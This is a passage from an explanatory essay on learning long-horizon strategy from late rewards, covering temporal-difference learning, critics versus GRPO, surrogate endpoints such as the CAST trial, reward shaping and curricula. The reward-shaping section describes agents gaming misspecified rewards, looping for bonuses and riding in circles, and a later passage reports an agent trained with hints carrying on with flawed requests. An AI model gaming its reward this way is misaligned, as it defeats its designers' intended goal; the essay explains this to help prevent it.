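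Better observations don't always help either. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) gave an agent perfect information about a mechanical puzzle, but the agent still had about an 80% chance of falling into repetitive sequences of actions. Moderate noise in the observations made these loops less common, perhaps because it gave the agent a reason to try something else.

Finding errors seems to be a skill that dense feedback can teach. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in a run, and the best succeeded in fewer than a third of cases. They then trained a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, on runs with each step labeled right or wrong. It located mistakes better than the large models did, including in a scientific field absent from its training. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench, a test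 of computer use, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But the labels came from people who could tell whether a step was wrong from the evidence available at the time, which is much harder for a step in a ten-year plan. A firm also can't repeat the same decade several times and choose the best attempt.

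## Turning a late reward into many small corrections

When nobody can reliably label the steps of a plan as right or wrong, a learner may have only the final result, and must work out which of its earlier actions helped or hurt. How well this works depends on how often the learner sees a good result and how much it can learn from each one.

### When almost every attempt fails

Barak and Edelman argue that the learning signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − q)^H. With 120 monthly steps and a 10% chance of a dead end each month, the agent succeeds about once in 310,000 attempts. All the other attempts earn zero, so their rewards can't be used to identify which of them contained good decisions.

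This is the p^H formula again, now describing how often the agent has a success to learn from. The problem is worst at the start of training. An agent that already avoids dead ends 99% of the time succeeds in 30% of its attempts, which gives it plenty to learn from. So the argument applies much more strongly to an agent that starts from nothing than to one that has already learned a lot from prediction or shorter tasks.

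It also assumes that the agent learns nothing from failure. Suppose 120 rooms stand in a row, each with ten doors. One door leads to the next room and the other nine end the attempt. An agent that picks doors at random gets through all the rooms once in 10¹²⁰ attempts on average. But an agent that remembers which door ended each attempt can retrace its path to that room and try a different door, so it fails at most nine times per room, or 1,080 times in all.

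This works because the agent sees each mistake immediately. If the wrong doors led to identical-looking rooms and the agent found out only at the end that it had failed, it would have to search through whole sequences again. Strategic mistakes often show up late in this way, as in the example of the unneeded power station.

The agent in the rooms can also start again any number of times. Barak and Edelman think this partly explains AlphaZero's success at chess and Go. The rules allow few moves, and a program can try a move, see what follows, and return to the same position to try another, which nobody can do with a real market.

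### What a longer horizon has to cost

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts, or *episodes*, needed to learn a good policy must grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, even in small environments. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that it need not. They considered environments with |S| states and |A| actions, where rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. The whole reward may arrive at the last step. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic terms, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

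|S|⁵ |A|⁴ (log H)³ / ε³

episodes. Going from ten steps to 10,000 multiplies this by at most 64, whereas a cost proportional to the horizon would rise by a factor of 1,000.

The algorithm needs fewer real episodes because it reuses old ones. It records what followed each action in each state. To test a new policy, it starts from the initial state and looks up the next unused record for each action the policy takes. This produces a simulated episode made of pieces of real ones. The algorithm runs real episodes only if the records run out too often. Whenever that happens, the new policy must be using some state-action pair at least twice as often as the earlier policies did. No pair can occur more than H times in an episode, so the use of each pair can double only about log H times.

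This shows that a long horizon doesn't have to make learning exponentially harder, but the guarantee is far from practical. With 20 states, five actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about two trillion episodes without the logarithms. Wang, Du and colleagues conjecture that the best possible figure is closer to |S||A|/ε², which would be 10,000 here, again without the logarithms. The number of policies their algorithm has to simulate also grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

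The algorithm's main limitation for strategy is that it relies on situations recurring. If every month of a ten-year plan is a new state, the number of states grows with the horizon, and so does the number of episodes required. The bound is also measured in episodes rather than time, and each of the firm's episodes lasts ten years.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured a different problem with long horizons, the difficulty of assigning credit. They trained neural networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward of 1 for each correct label, and artificially lengthened the horizon h from 1 up to 256. At h = 1, training credited each reward only to the label that had earned it. At longer horizons, it also gave some of the credit to earlier labels, which had nothing to do with the reward. The network needed more examples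 for this misplaced credit to average out.

Their analysis predicts that the variance of the training signal is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ comes from the task itself and Π from misplaced credit. The bracket is 0 at h = 1, 8.1 at h = 10 and about 98 at h = 100. The number of examples needed should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount roughly proportional to the horizon. The number that the networks needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

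Needing training in proportion to the horizon is much better than needing exponentially more. But in Hilton and colleagues' experiment, each digit was random regardless of the network's earlier answers, so there were no dead ends and no need to explore. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the difficulty of finding useful feedback. It measures how much more training a longer horizon requires when an agent already receives rewards, while Barak and Edelman's argument is mostly about agents that don't yet receive them.

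### Temporal-difference learning

The standard way to pass a late reward back to earlier steps is *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe it as the most central and novel idea in the field. The learner keeps a value function V and, after every step, applies the update

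V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the state the agent was in, s′ is the state it reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate, r + γV(s′), and the old one. The update is a form of bootstrapping because the new estimate contains V(s′).

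Suppose an agent always goes from A to B to C and then to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let all values start at 0, with the end fixed at 0. On the first pass, the values of A and B don't change, because neither step brings a reward and the next state's value is still 0. The step from C brings the reward, so V(C) rises to 0 + 0.5(1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass, V(A) stays at 0 because V(B) is still 0 when A is updated, but V(B) then rises to 0.25 because V(C) is 0.5. On the third pass, V(A) rises to 0.125.

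| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

After ten passes, V(A) is about 0.95, close to its true value of 1. In a chain of 120 steps, the first state's value would not change until pass 120. But these passes don't require new experience, since the learner can replay the same recorded episode.

Once V(C) is accurate, TD learning lets the agent learn about other states without reaching the end. If the agent discovers a new state D that leads to C, it can use V(C) to update V(D) one step later.

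TD learning can also combine records that each cover only part of a process. Suppose some firms' records show how small workshops became national brands in five years, and other firms' records show how often national brands were still profitable five years later. TD learning can estimate a workshop's ten-year value even if no record covers all ten years. By contrast, the guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for imitation requires demonstrations of the entire task.

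However, some of the records must include outcomes. Suppose no episode reaches the end and the agent never receives a reward. With γ = 1, a value function that gives every state the same value, such as 0.7, satisfies the update, because the bracket is always 0 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. With γ below 1, the values shrink towards 0, which is just as useless for choosing between states. TD learning can only spread information about outcomes that the records already contain, so a learner can have zero TD error without having learned anything about which strategies succeed.

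### Bootstrapping or waiting for the result

Instead of bootstrapping, the learner can wait for the episode to end and move each state's value directly towards the total reward that followed. In the chain, this would raise A, B and C to 0.5 after one pass. But each update relies on a single result, so the method is noisy when luck plays a large part.

Suppose 100 firms have reached a 30% market share, and 30 of them later succeeded. One more firm gets there by a new route and fails. If the learner waits for the result, its only evidence about the new route is one failure, which suggests a value of 0. If it bootstraps, it gives the new route the value of the position it led to, about 0.3. When the true chance of success is 30%, a single result has a typical error of about 0.46, compared with about 0.05 for the average of 100 results.

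Bootstrapping is better here only if the route makes no difference once the firm has its market share. If the firm got there by cutting its research budget, and the state doesn't include research, the learner will give the firm the same value as its healthier rivals. More data won't fix this, because the learner will keep using the same average to value the new route. If it waits for real results instead, it will eventually give the route a lower value, because firms that take it tend to fail. Many algorithms use a setting λ to mix the two methods. With λ = 0, they bootstrap at every step, and with λ = 1, they wait for the real result.

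The learner could instead put more information into the state. A language model, for example, can read the full history of a firm. But two firms almost never have identical histories, so the learner has to estimate the value of each history from similar ones. It does this with a neural network or another *function approximator*, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others.

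When a learner bootstraps from approximate values, a small constant bias can add up, as it did in the firm's cash forecasts. The values can even grow without limit. Suppose a value function has one adjustable number w, and gives state X the value w and state Y the value 2w. X always leads to Y, Y always leads to the end, and there is no reward, so w should be 0. If w starts at 1, Y's value is twice X's, so the learner raises w to bring X's value closer to Y's, but this also raises Y's value. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, each update at X multiplies w by 1.1, so w is almost 14,000 after 100 such updates.

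If the learner also updates at Y every time, each pass multiplies w by 0.66 and the error shrinks toward zero. The problem arises when the learner trains on X without training enough on Y. A collection of recent company records could have the same imbalance, because many would cover only a firm's early years. TD learning can combine such incomplete records, but doing so with a function approximator is risky.

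### TD-Gammon

The most famous early success of TD learning is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM and described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). A neural network estimated the value of each position, which the program used to choose its moves. The network learned with a version of the TD update that includes the setting λ.

According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, the program's 1993 version trained on 1.5 million games against itself and played only slightly worse than the best humans. In 1998, the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by just eight points. It also rated some opening moves differently from human experts, who later adopted its ratings. TD-Gammon therefore learned to make good long-range judgements that nobody had shown it, starting from the results of finished games.

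Backgammon suits this method unusually well. The dice lead the program into varied positions, so it explores even if it always plays the move it rates highest. Both players see the whole board, so there is no hidden state. Games also end fairly quickly, and the rules always determine who won. A firm may benefit from random events in the same way, but it has none of the other advantages.

### Why language models dropped the value function

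Reinforcement learning for language-model agents often provides a single reward at the end of the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent sees only part of the state, takes a series of actions such as calls to software tools, and receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. Many developers replaced the learned value function, like Gao and colleagues' critic, with a comparison between several attempts at the same task, even though a critic looks ideal for this set-up.

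The best-known method of this kind is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes every token of an attempt more or less likely according to that one score.

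For a mathematics problem that takes a minute, a simple alternative to training a critic is to run eight attempts and compare them. This saves a lot of computing, because a critic for a language model is often a second network as large as the model itself. A new critic can also do harm at first, because its poor estimates add noise to the training signal.

On long, difficult tasks, the agent often learns nothing from comparing its attempts. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and every score in those groups is 0. GRPO also gives the same score to the command that fixed a bug and to the 50 useless commands before it.

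### What T1 gained from a critic

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) went back to using a critic to train an agent for long tasks in a Linux terminal, such as searching hundreds of versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault. The agent was a language model with 122 billion parameters, and the critic was a second network of the same size. At the end of each attempt, the agent received a reward equal to the number of automatic tests it had passed, divided by 20. This reward distinguishes a nearly finished attempt from a hopeless one, but it depends on people choosing tests that measure progress well.

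T1 doesn't use the critic to bootstrap. It sets γ = λ = 1, so the TD errors from any point to the end add up to

R − V(s),

the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. Suppose the critic estimates 0.30 until the agent fixes a bug, then 0.45 until the end, and the final reward is 0.50. The fix and all the earlier actions get a score of 0.20, while the later actions get only 0.05. With λ = 0, the fix would score 0.15 and the actions before it would score 0, which identifies the important step more precisely. But then any error in the critic's estimates would go directly into the scores. Yang and colleagues avoided this risk because they could obtain a real final reward for every attempt they trained on.

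They trained the critic before using it to train the agent. They measured its quality by *explained variance*, the share of the variation in final rewards that its estimates account for. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always gives the same estimate scores 0. In an earlier run, a critic that had not been pretrained scored −33.6 at the start and was below 0 for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The pretrained critic never fell below 0 and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

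A better critic didn't always produce a better agent. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, faster training made the critic useful after 30 steps instead of 50, but the agent's rewards stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that when nearly all hard tasks earn zero reward, a critic can learn to predict rewards very well without helping the agent. The constant value function in the chain example has the same problem.

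The finished agent, also called T1, did better than its starting points on three tests. The middle column gives results after the model learned from examples of successful work, and the last column gives them after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original model | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (% solved) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
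| Terminal-Bench Hard (% solved) | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average score, with partial credit) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning produced a fairly small gain on the longest tasks, improving the score by 18%, compared with 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On that benchmark, the agent's success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. Results on shorter tasks are also a poor guide to which model is best on longer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 51.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, yet scored 37.3 on the long-horizon test, well above T1.

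It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the critic. Yang and colleagues trained another agent with GRPO, using the same reward and amount of hardware. It solved 51.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 training steps, while the agent with the critic solved 56.2% after 10, a difference of four tasks. They didn't report a score for the GRPO agent beyond step 20, whereas the agent with the critic reached 64.0% at step 110. They also didn't run an experiment that changed only the reward, so the table shows the effect of the whole training method.

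Part of the improvement may come from persistence. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained agent took an average of 94 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed to solve, it took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took between 6 and 40. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol could read and write more text at once and reason before acting. Still, the agent seems to have learned to persist more successfully than it learned to recognise when an approach was hopeless.

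The training procedure may have contributed to this weakness. To save time, it started 560 attempts per step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts tended to be on the hardest and longest tasks, so the agent got less practice at those where the critic should matter most. A strategist that learned only from ventures that finished early would similarly lack practice with long ones.

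In another run, the agent was supposed to summarise its history when it ran out of room to store it, but 98.3% of its attempts at a full summary failed. With that history hidden from it, the agent repeated work it had already finished, and its average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Yang and colleagues point out that further training on such attempts can't restore the history that was missing when the agent made its choices.

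### Starting from the middle

An agent that almost never reaches the reward from the beginning can practise from a later point. In the 120-month plan where each step has a 10% chance of hitting a dead end, the agent succeeds once in 310,000 attempts from the beginning, but 35% of the time from month 110. Once it has mastered the last ten months, it can start from month 100 and again succeed about 35% of the time at first. Twelve such stages would cover the whole plan, so the difficulty grows in proportion to the plan's length instead of exponentially.

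Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out which starting points teach the most. If an agent succeeds from a state with probability p, its results have a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.1 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. An agent learns little from states where it almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Under simplifying assumptions about how strongly each state affects training, the best method is to choose states in proportion to

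d(s) · σ(s),

where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s. In a small maze, this rule first chose starting points near the goal and then moved back towards the entrance as the agent improved. Nobody had to design the sequence of lessons.

Calculating σ exactly would take many extra attempts, so the practical method, VSR, uses a rough estimate. It saves partial attempts from recent successes and assumes that the chance of success rises steadily from the agent's usual success rate at the start to 100% at the end. If the agent usually succeeds 10% of the time, the estimated chance halfway through is 55%. The estimated σ is then 0.30 at the start, 0.50 halfway and 0.29 when 90% of the attempt is complete, so VSR restarts most often from around the middle. The agent makes several new attempts from the chosen point, and GRPO compares their results.

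Wang, Liu and Wang tested VSR on mathematics problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the navigation tasks in BabyAI. It beat ordinary GRPO and a related method on most of the tests while generating fewer tokens per update. But VSR can save partial attempts only if some attempts succeed. When the agent almost never succeeds, the researchers suggest starting it partway through an expert's successful attempt, at a point where it has a chance of succeeding, and letting it work out the remaining steps itself.

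Records of successful companies would be useful here if anyone could restart a company from its position in year seven. An agent can restart a mathematics problem by reloading the text of a half-finished solution, and a puzzle program can restore an earlier board. Researchers could start thousands of simulated firms from a real company's recorded position, but they would need a simulator that correctly predicts which firms succeed over the next three years.

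## Using early measurements in place of late outcomes

A firm can predict the result of a plan from an early measurement instead of simulating the plan's last years. Firms already do this when they judge a new product by its first six months of sales. Medical researchers and economists call such a measurement a *surrogate*, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it can substitute for the outcome.

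### The surrogate condition

Suppose a firm introduces a loyalty scheme in half of its shops, chosen at random, and wants to know how much the scheme will add to ten-year profit. Let W record whether a shop has the scheme, X what the firm knew about the shop beforehand, S the shop's sales figures after six months, and Y its ten-year profit. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that S is a valid surrogate if

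Y ⊥ W | S, X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, once someone knows S and X, learning whether the shop had the scheme tells them nothing more about its profit. The condition fails if the scheme also exhausts the staff, who resign in year three. A shop with the scheme would then have worse prospects than a shop with the same early sales and no scheme.

The firm also has to know how early sales relate to ten-year profit. Its experiment can't show this for another ten years, but records of older shops can. Using those records requires a second condition, *comparability*. Shops with the same S and X must have the same expected profit in the old records as in the experiment. If online competitors have arrived since then, good early sales may no longer predict the same ten-year profit.

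Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, prove that a randomised experiment and these two conditions are enough. The firm uses the old records to estimate

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the expected profit of a shop with those early figures. This is the *surrogate index*. The effect of the scheme on ten-year profit equals its effect on the average index. For example, suppose the scheme raises the share of customers who return by four percentage points and average spending by £2. In the old records, each extra point goes with £3,000 more ten-year profit, and each extra pound of spending with £5,000 more. The estimated effect is 4 × 3,000 + 2 × 5,000 = £22,000 per shop.

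The index is in effect a value function whose state consists of S and X. Like bootstrapping, it therefore gives wrong estimates for any action that changes something the state leaves out. Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early measurements so that fewer of the action's effects go unmeasured.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. An earlier trial had assigned people to the programme at random and followed them for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They used the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare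 payments relate to employment over all nine years.

The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares two early estimates of this figure. One assumes that the average effect so far will continue, and the other uses the index.

| Quarters observed | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
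| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple extrapolation was nearly double the true effect because the programme's effect faded. The results for earnings were similar. The true gain was $249 a quarter, and six quarters of data gave estimates of $239 with the index and $327 by extrapolation. Athey and colleagues also report that the index reduced the standard error of the employment estimate by 35%. A prediction made after six quarters leaves out the luck that affects people later, so it is less noisy than the real outcome.

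The task was a little easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used in the index, which account for about two of the 6.4 points. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the same programme, fitting the index differently, and found that the estimate moved closer to the truth when the index included more quarters and more kinds of measurement.

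Because the nine-year results exist, Athey and colleagues could also check the two conditions. The surrogate condition passed, because once they had six quarters of data, knowing who was in the programme barely helped predict employment. The comparability condition failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a gap three times its standard error.

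The estimate probably stayed accurate because the same gap affected both groups. If everyone in Riverside does 1.1 points worse than the index predicts, the error cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. It would not cancel if the gap were larger for people whose early results the programme had improved.

Both checks required the nine-year results, and the estimate depends mostly on the conditions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogate condition and kept comparability, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. They suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. This could work for job training, which governments try repeatedly, but a firm entering a market that didn't exist five years ago would find no relevant index in the library.

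The index can fail even for another job-training programme. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examined Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people, and found that the standard index substantially underestimated its effect on earnings and employment in the fourth year. In ordinary records, people with low early earnings often have lower ability and tend to earn less later too. Job Corps participants earned little at first partly because they were in class, which is apparently why the index underestimated the programme's later effect. Adding more background variables didn't fix the error. A strategist could easily underestimate a firm in the same way when its profits are low because it is building a factory.

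### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. People who had them were at almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications, according to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, effectively suppressed the irregular beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, before any trial had tested whether they reduced deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

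The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested the drugs on patients who had survived a heart attack. According to 2 Minute Medicine, researchers first gave patients the drugs to find those in whom at least one drug suppressed 80–90% of the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. So the drugs had already succeeded on the proxy in the patients whose survival the trial measured.

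Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden deaths, but there were 43 among patients taking them and 16 among those on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

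*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial result from high-risk patients after a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. The comparability condition applies here too, even though the trial measured a real outcome instead of a surrogate.

### How an action can improve the proxy and worsen the outcome

Statisticians call a case like CAST the *surrogate paradox*, where an action improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the action makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways this can happen.

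The action may have a harmful effect that bypasses the proxy. In a simple linear model,

total effect = (effect on proxy) × (effect of proxy on outcome) + direct effect.

If a drug prevented two deaths per 100 patients by suppressing irregular heartbeats but caused seven in another way, it would cause a net five extra deaths per 100, about the difference in CAST. The figures of two and seven are invented, and Fleming and DeMets say that even in hindsight they can only speculate about the real mechanism.

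A third factor may also drive both the proxy and the outcome. Firms with strong demand hire many salespeople and make large profits, so the number of salespeople predicts profit. But a firm with weak demand that hires 50 more salespeople will improve the proxy and lose money.

Finally, the action may improve the proxy for some people while the outcome depends on others. Suppose a discount attracts 100 bargain hunters who never return and drives away 20 loyal customers, each worth £500. The number of customers rises by 80, but the firm loses £10,000, less whatever the bargain hunters spend.

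The same proxy can be reliable for one action and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Yet in a Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Someone judging a new treatment by cholesterol alone couldn't have known which result to expect.

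Shafie Khorassani and colleagues estimate the risk of a paradox from earlier trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome. If treatment effects on the two moved together across many trials, a large enough improvement in the proxy makes harm unlikely. Fleming and DeMets would mostly use proxies to decide which treatments deserve a full trial. Both suggestions seem sensible for medicine, but they require someone to eventually run long trials.

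An optimiser makes these problems worse because it selects for whatever raises the proxy. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm that judges advertisements by clicks. Among informative advertisements, clicks probably predict purchases. But if the firm searches for the advertisement with the most clicks, it may choose clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in buying. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the website, reduces the bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. Reinforcement learning is this kind of search, applied to whatever reward its designers specify.

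### Intermediate rewards that can't mislead

To speed up training, a designer can keep the final reward and add smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call *reward shaping*. Carelessly chosen additions can change which behavior earns the most total reward.

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and can walk to a doorway. From the doorway, it can deliver a parcel, which earns 10 and ends the task, or go back to the corridor. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, delivering at once is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and walking back and forth is worth nothing. The designer now adds a bonus of 1 each time the robot reaches the doorway from the corridor. Delivering at once becomes worth 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. But walking back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the best policy is now never to deliver the parcel. In a similar case from a 1998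 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and for each move from s to s′ adds the reward

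F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the doorway has a potential of 1 and the corridor and the finished task each have a potential of 0, walking to the doorway now earns 0.99 and walking back loses 1. After discounting, a round trip earns 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the loop again earns nothing. Delivering at once earns 0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 9.9, the same as without the bonus.

This works for any potential, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

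γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential at the end is 0, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

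A good potential can still greatly reduce training. In a 120-month plan, the agent could use it in month three to judge whether its position had improved. If Φ is a value function, the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the error that temporal-difference learning computes at every step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess, which the real rewards can later correct.

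The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. If the real reward never arrives, the bonuses over a complete episode add up to the same total for every policy, so they don't help identify the best strategy. A designer might end each episode after six months and leave out the final subtraction. The agent then earns γ⁶Φ(s₆) − Φ(s₀), so it will try to reach the state with the highest potential in month six. That makes Φ a surrogate, and the agent's strategy will be good only if the surrogate condition holds for every action the agent might find.

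### Scoring each step, or explaining it

A *step-level reward* scores individual actions, so someone or something has to judge each one. Gao and colleagues used a critic to judge actions in household tasks, and their agent did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the critic had learned from the results of short tasks. A critic for ten-year plans would need either the results of such plans or a surrogate for those results.

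Designers can also keep the reward unchanged and have the environment give the agent more information at each step. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) did this in *Environments as Scaffold* with small language models, which were still rewarded only for the outcome of the whole task. Early in training, the environment sometimes suggested a next action, such as entering the laboratory. Later, it sometimes revealed more about the state, such as how far the task had progressed. Nobody scored the agent's steps, but whoever wrote the hints had to know what counted as progress.

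Yuan and colleagues trained two models, with four and eight billion parameters, using three reinforcement learning methods. They tested the models without hints on ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks and on conversations that required software tools. Training with hints raised the average score by 2.82 percentage points over training without them. On ScienceWorld alone, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 7.0 points. These improvements are modest, and they are based on the best scores from repeated tests during training, which may exaggerate what a user would get.

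With one of the training methods, the hints also made the smaller model worse at noticing when a user's request left out essential information. Its score on these tasks fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints had made the agent too willing to follow cues and carry on. A strategist with that habit would act on a flawed brief without questioning it.

The hints didn't help on AppWorld, a harder test in which agents operate simulated apps. Neither model earned any reward during training, with or without the hints.

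## Training on short gradable tasks and testing on longer ones

The two models learned nothing from AppWorld because none of their attempts earned a reward. Developers usually avoid this problem by training agents on tasks short enough for some attempts to succeed. They then rely on the skills carrying over to longer tasks.

### Silent groups

An agent trained with GRPO or a similar method learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each of G attempts succeeds with probability q. The chance that they all succeed or all fail is

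q^G + (1 − q)^G.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often a group of eight attempts gives no training signal because all of them succeed or all of them fail. This happens in 43% of groups when the success rate q is 10%, and in 66% when q is 5%, but in fewer than 1% when q is 50%. Tasks that are too easy waste just as much effort, since the figure is also 66% when q is 95%.

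An agent quickly reaches the silent range as tasks get longer. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the task. It completes a 14-step task about half the time, so it can learn from almost every group. At 58 steps, it succeeds 5% of the time and two-thirds of groups are silent. At 116 steps, 98% of groups are silent.

Partial credit, which T1's reward also gave, restores some of the signal because failed attempts can still pass different numbers of checks. Christiano suggested the other common remedy, a *curriculum* that starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the agent improves.

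Training on short, gradable tasks helps with long-term strategy only if the skills transfer. They might transfer to longer tasks, to other domains, or to tasks that nobody can grade. A model trained on short coding tasks would need all three kinds of transfer to plan strategy over ten years, but an experiment can show one kind without showing the others.

### Chains of school mathematics problems

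In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks by joining problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, so that each answer determined a number in the next problem. In their example, a babysitter's earnings of $10 set the price of a wallet in the second problem at $100. The buyer needs $5 more, so a letter in the third problem has five pages. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was right.

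The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small three-billion-parameter model, on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Three comparison models used the same amount of computing without this curriculum. The table gives the percentage of new chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
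| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if errors were independent it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Some of the gap may also arise because later problems use earlier answers, which can be awkward numbers. Either way, making an agent better at each separate step may not make it good at the whole task.

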